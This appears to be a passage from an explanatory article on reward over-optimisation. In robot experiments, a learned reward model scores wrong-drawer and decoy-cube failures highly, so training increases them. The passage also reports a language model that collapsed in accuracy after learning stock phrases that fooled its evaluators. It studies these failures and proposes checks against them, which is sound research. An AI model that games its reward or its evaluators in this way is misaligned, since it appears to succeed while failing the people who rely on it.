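Stronger optimisation can reverse the gain in success. Luo and colleagues also started from a second policy, on a different drawer layout, that had already had some training on learned rewards. It succeeded in 23.0% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 16.6%. Robometer's scores averaged .70 for its wrong-drawer failures and .63 for its successes, which implies an average of about .13 for its other failures. The table shows the formula's results for these numbers, again using one score per class.

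| β | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 46% |
| 0.05 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.02 | 4% | 96% |

At first, successes and wrong-drawer attempts both replace low-scoring failures, so the success rate rises. Once few of those failures remain, wrong-drawer attempts can become more common only by replacing successes, so any further increase lowers the success rate. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in language models.

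Actual training from this policy did not get that far. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. Optimisation went much further in a more restricted experiment, where Luo and colleagues kept the policy fixed and trained only the choice among 24 noise patterns from which the policy generates its actions. In two runs with the GRPO algorithm, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Robometer's average score more than doubled in both runs. With the true completion reward, the same method reached 54 and 58 successes.

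Under strong optimisation, the highest individual scores matter more than the average scores for successes and failures. Among 20,992 attempts from the second drawer layout, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest were wrong-drawer failures. Even a reward that scores successes higher on average can cause this collapse if a few failures get the highest scores.

### Predictions for stacking cubes

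Luo and colleagues used a second task to test whether they could predict the problem before training. A robot arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy more often would mean stacking the target less often. The relevant comparison is therefore between the scores for stacking the target and stacking the decoy.

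Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube was there. With a nearly red decoy in that position, decoy stacks averaged .67 and target stacks .55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training a policy on these scores would increase decoy stacks, and they rose from 20% to 69%. When trained on true success instead, the policy made no decoy stacks.

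With the two cubes swapped, Robometer gave target stacks an average score of .73 and decoy stacks .52. Decoy stacks were now predicted not to increase, and they fell from 18% to 0. In a third arrangement, the target was back in the first position, but training mixed nearly red decoys with blue ones, which Robometer scored much lower. The policy chose the same position for both colours, and on balance the scores favoured the target's position. As predicted, decoy stacks again fell from 18% to 0. Success reached 88% with the cubes swapped and 84% in the third arrangement.

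The swapped arrangement also shows how the rule can be misapplied. Decoy stacks scored .52 there, above the average of .34 for all attempts, so comparing them with that average would have wrongly predicted an increase. Applying the rule requires knowing which attempts the failure can replace, and that depends on how the starting policy behaves.

### A check before training

The rule needs only attempts by the starting policy, so a builder can apply it before any training:

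1. Run the starting policy once on the planned test set-ups.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the learned reward.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with the mean score of the attempts they can replace. In the drawer task these are all attempts, and in the stacking task they are the target stacks.

If the wrong-object failures score higher, training will probably make them more common. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the check took 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run took 5,040. A simulator can label the outcomes automatically, and on a physical robot a person can label them from video. In the starting policy's 120 attempts on the physical robot, Robometer's mean score was .59 for wrong-drawer failures and .10 overall, which was a warning sign there too.

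The prediction held in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues tested it, and they had made seven of the nine predictions before training. In the restricted drawer experiments, the difference between the wrong-drawer mean and the overall mean correlated at .80 with the later change in wrong-drawer failures. The AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures correlated with that change at only .10.

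The check has limits that matter in a new kitchen. It covers only failures that someone has thought of in advance and that the starting policy already produces. If the policy has never hidden the lid from the camera, there are no hiding attempts to score. The mean is also unreliable for rare failures, such as the 8.3% on the physical robot, which amounts to just 10 attempts.

### Putting the other objects back

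Once the check gives a warning, the reward has to change. In these tasks, the robot earned reward for moving an object the instruction did not name. Luo and colleagues removed that source of reward without retraining Robometer. After each attempt, they restored the simulator's state at each of the eight frames Robometer would see, moved every unnamed object back to its starting position, and rendered the frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer in its original position.

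The change lowered the mean score of wrong-drawer failures from .61 to .19, below the new overall mean of .27, while the mean score of successes fell only from .64 to .61. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused the problem, the robot never stacked the decoy after training, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the drawer policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training.

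Two comparisons help explain why it worked. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back still led to more wrong-object failures, so the benefit came from moving objects back. Training on a simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, reduced successes on the drawers from 88 to 25 out of 512. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer by more than 1 mm, so they earned no reward under this rule.

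The repair requires a simulator, because a real attempt can't be filmed again with the drawer in an earlier position. The physical results come from policies trained in simulation, and a builder who can only train in a real kitchen would need a different method. The re-rendered frames can also omit side effects. If the robot knocks over a jug while lifting the saucepan lid, the jug is upright again in the frames that Robometer scores. The repair would not help if the robot's arm blocked the camera, because the arm stays in the same place in the re-rendered frames.

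### What other safeguards leave open

A stronger KL penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting behaviour, but it does not change which outcomes score above average. In Luo and colleagues' runs from the second starting policy, success had risen by 3.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 2.0 halfway through training. By the end, success had risen by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8, so stopping early would have limited both increases. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

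How far a policy should move also depends on how much data the reward was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper bound on the true gain in a simplified model of language-model training:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward, *p* is the share of answers that are relevant to a prompt, and σ is the spread of the true reward. With *p* = 0.01, the logarithm is 7.6 for 100,000 comparisons and 9.9 for a million. Ten times as much data raises the bound by only about 14%, and increasing *K* can't raise it further. The bound applies to comparisons that are correct apart from random noise, so it doesn't cover systematic errors, such as a reward that stays the same whichever drawer the instruction names.

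Another option is to combine several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of several language tasks. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed more once a policy had trained against one of them. Combining five models made training more robust, especially when they had been pretrained separately, but it did not help with errors they all shared, such as a bias toward long summaries. Averaging the two robot reward models in the drawer experiment would not have corrected their error either, because both gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer when the instruction was to open the top one.

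Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on school mathematics using the average judgement of four evaluators as the reward. Accuracy improved at first and then collapsed, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which most of the evaluators accepted. In a separate test with a single evaluator, accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator was given the true answer for 10% of the questions, and declined only slightly when it was given the answer for 1%.

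That result suggests that a small amount of true feedback could help robots too, although the two settings are very different. A person might check one lid attempt in every hundred. Luo and colleagues tried something related by training a small success classifier on 384 labelled drawer attempts and multiplying its output by Robometer's score. Starting from the second policy, this raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. But the classifier did just as well without Robometer's learned reward.

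Other methods detect unfamiliar situations. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward from expert videos and adds a detector for states unlike those in the videos. The reward matched or beat hand-written ones on several of 14 simulated tasks. Such a detector could catch a gripper that covers the camera, but it may miss a robot that opens the wrong drawer in an ordinary way, and it could penalise a useful recovery that no expert had to make.

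Keeping a sparse task reward gives the agent some incentive to finish the task, but that reward must outweigh what the agent can gain from the learned reward's mistakes. *AtomicRL* (2026) found that detailed intermediate rewards help most when the policy rarely succeeds, but can later draw the policy toward local gains at the expense of the final goal. The method therefore gradually reduces their weight so that the final success reward dominates by the end of training. The method needs a reliable success signal throughout training.

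Detecting over-optimisation requires a measure of success that is independent of the learned reward and includes the outcomes that could get worse. Even the true completion reward in the drawer experiment ignored some outcomes people might care about. After training on it, the share of attempts that successfully opened the middle drawer but also pulled the upper one further open rose by 3.7 percentage points. For the saucepan lid, the builder would need to record which other objects moved and how hard the gripper pressed, as well as running the usual success check, and stop training if either gets worse.
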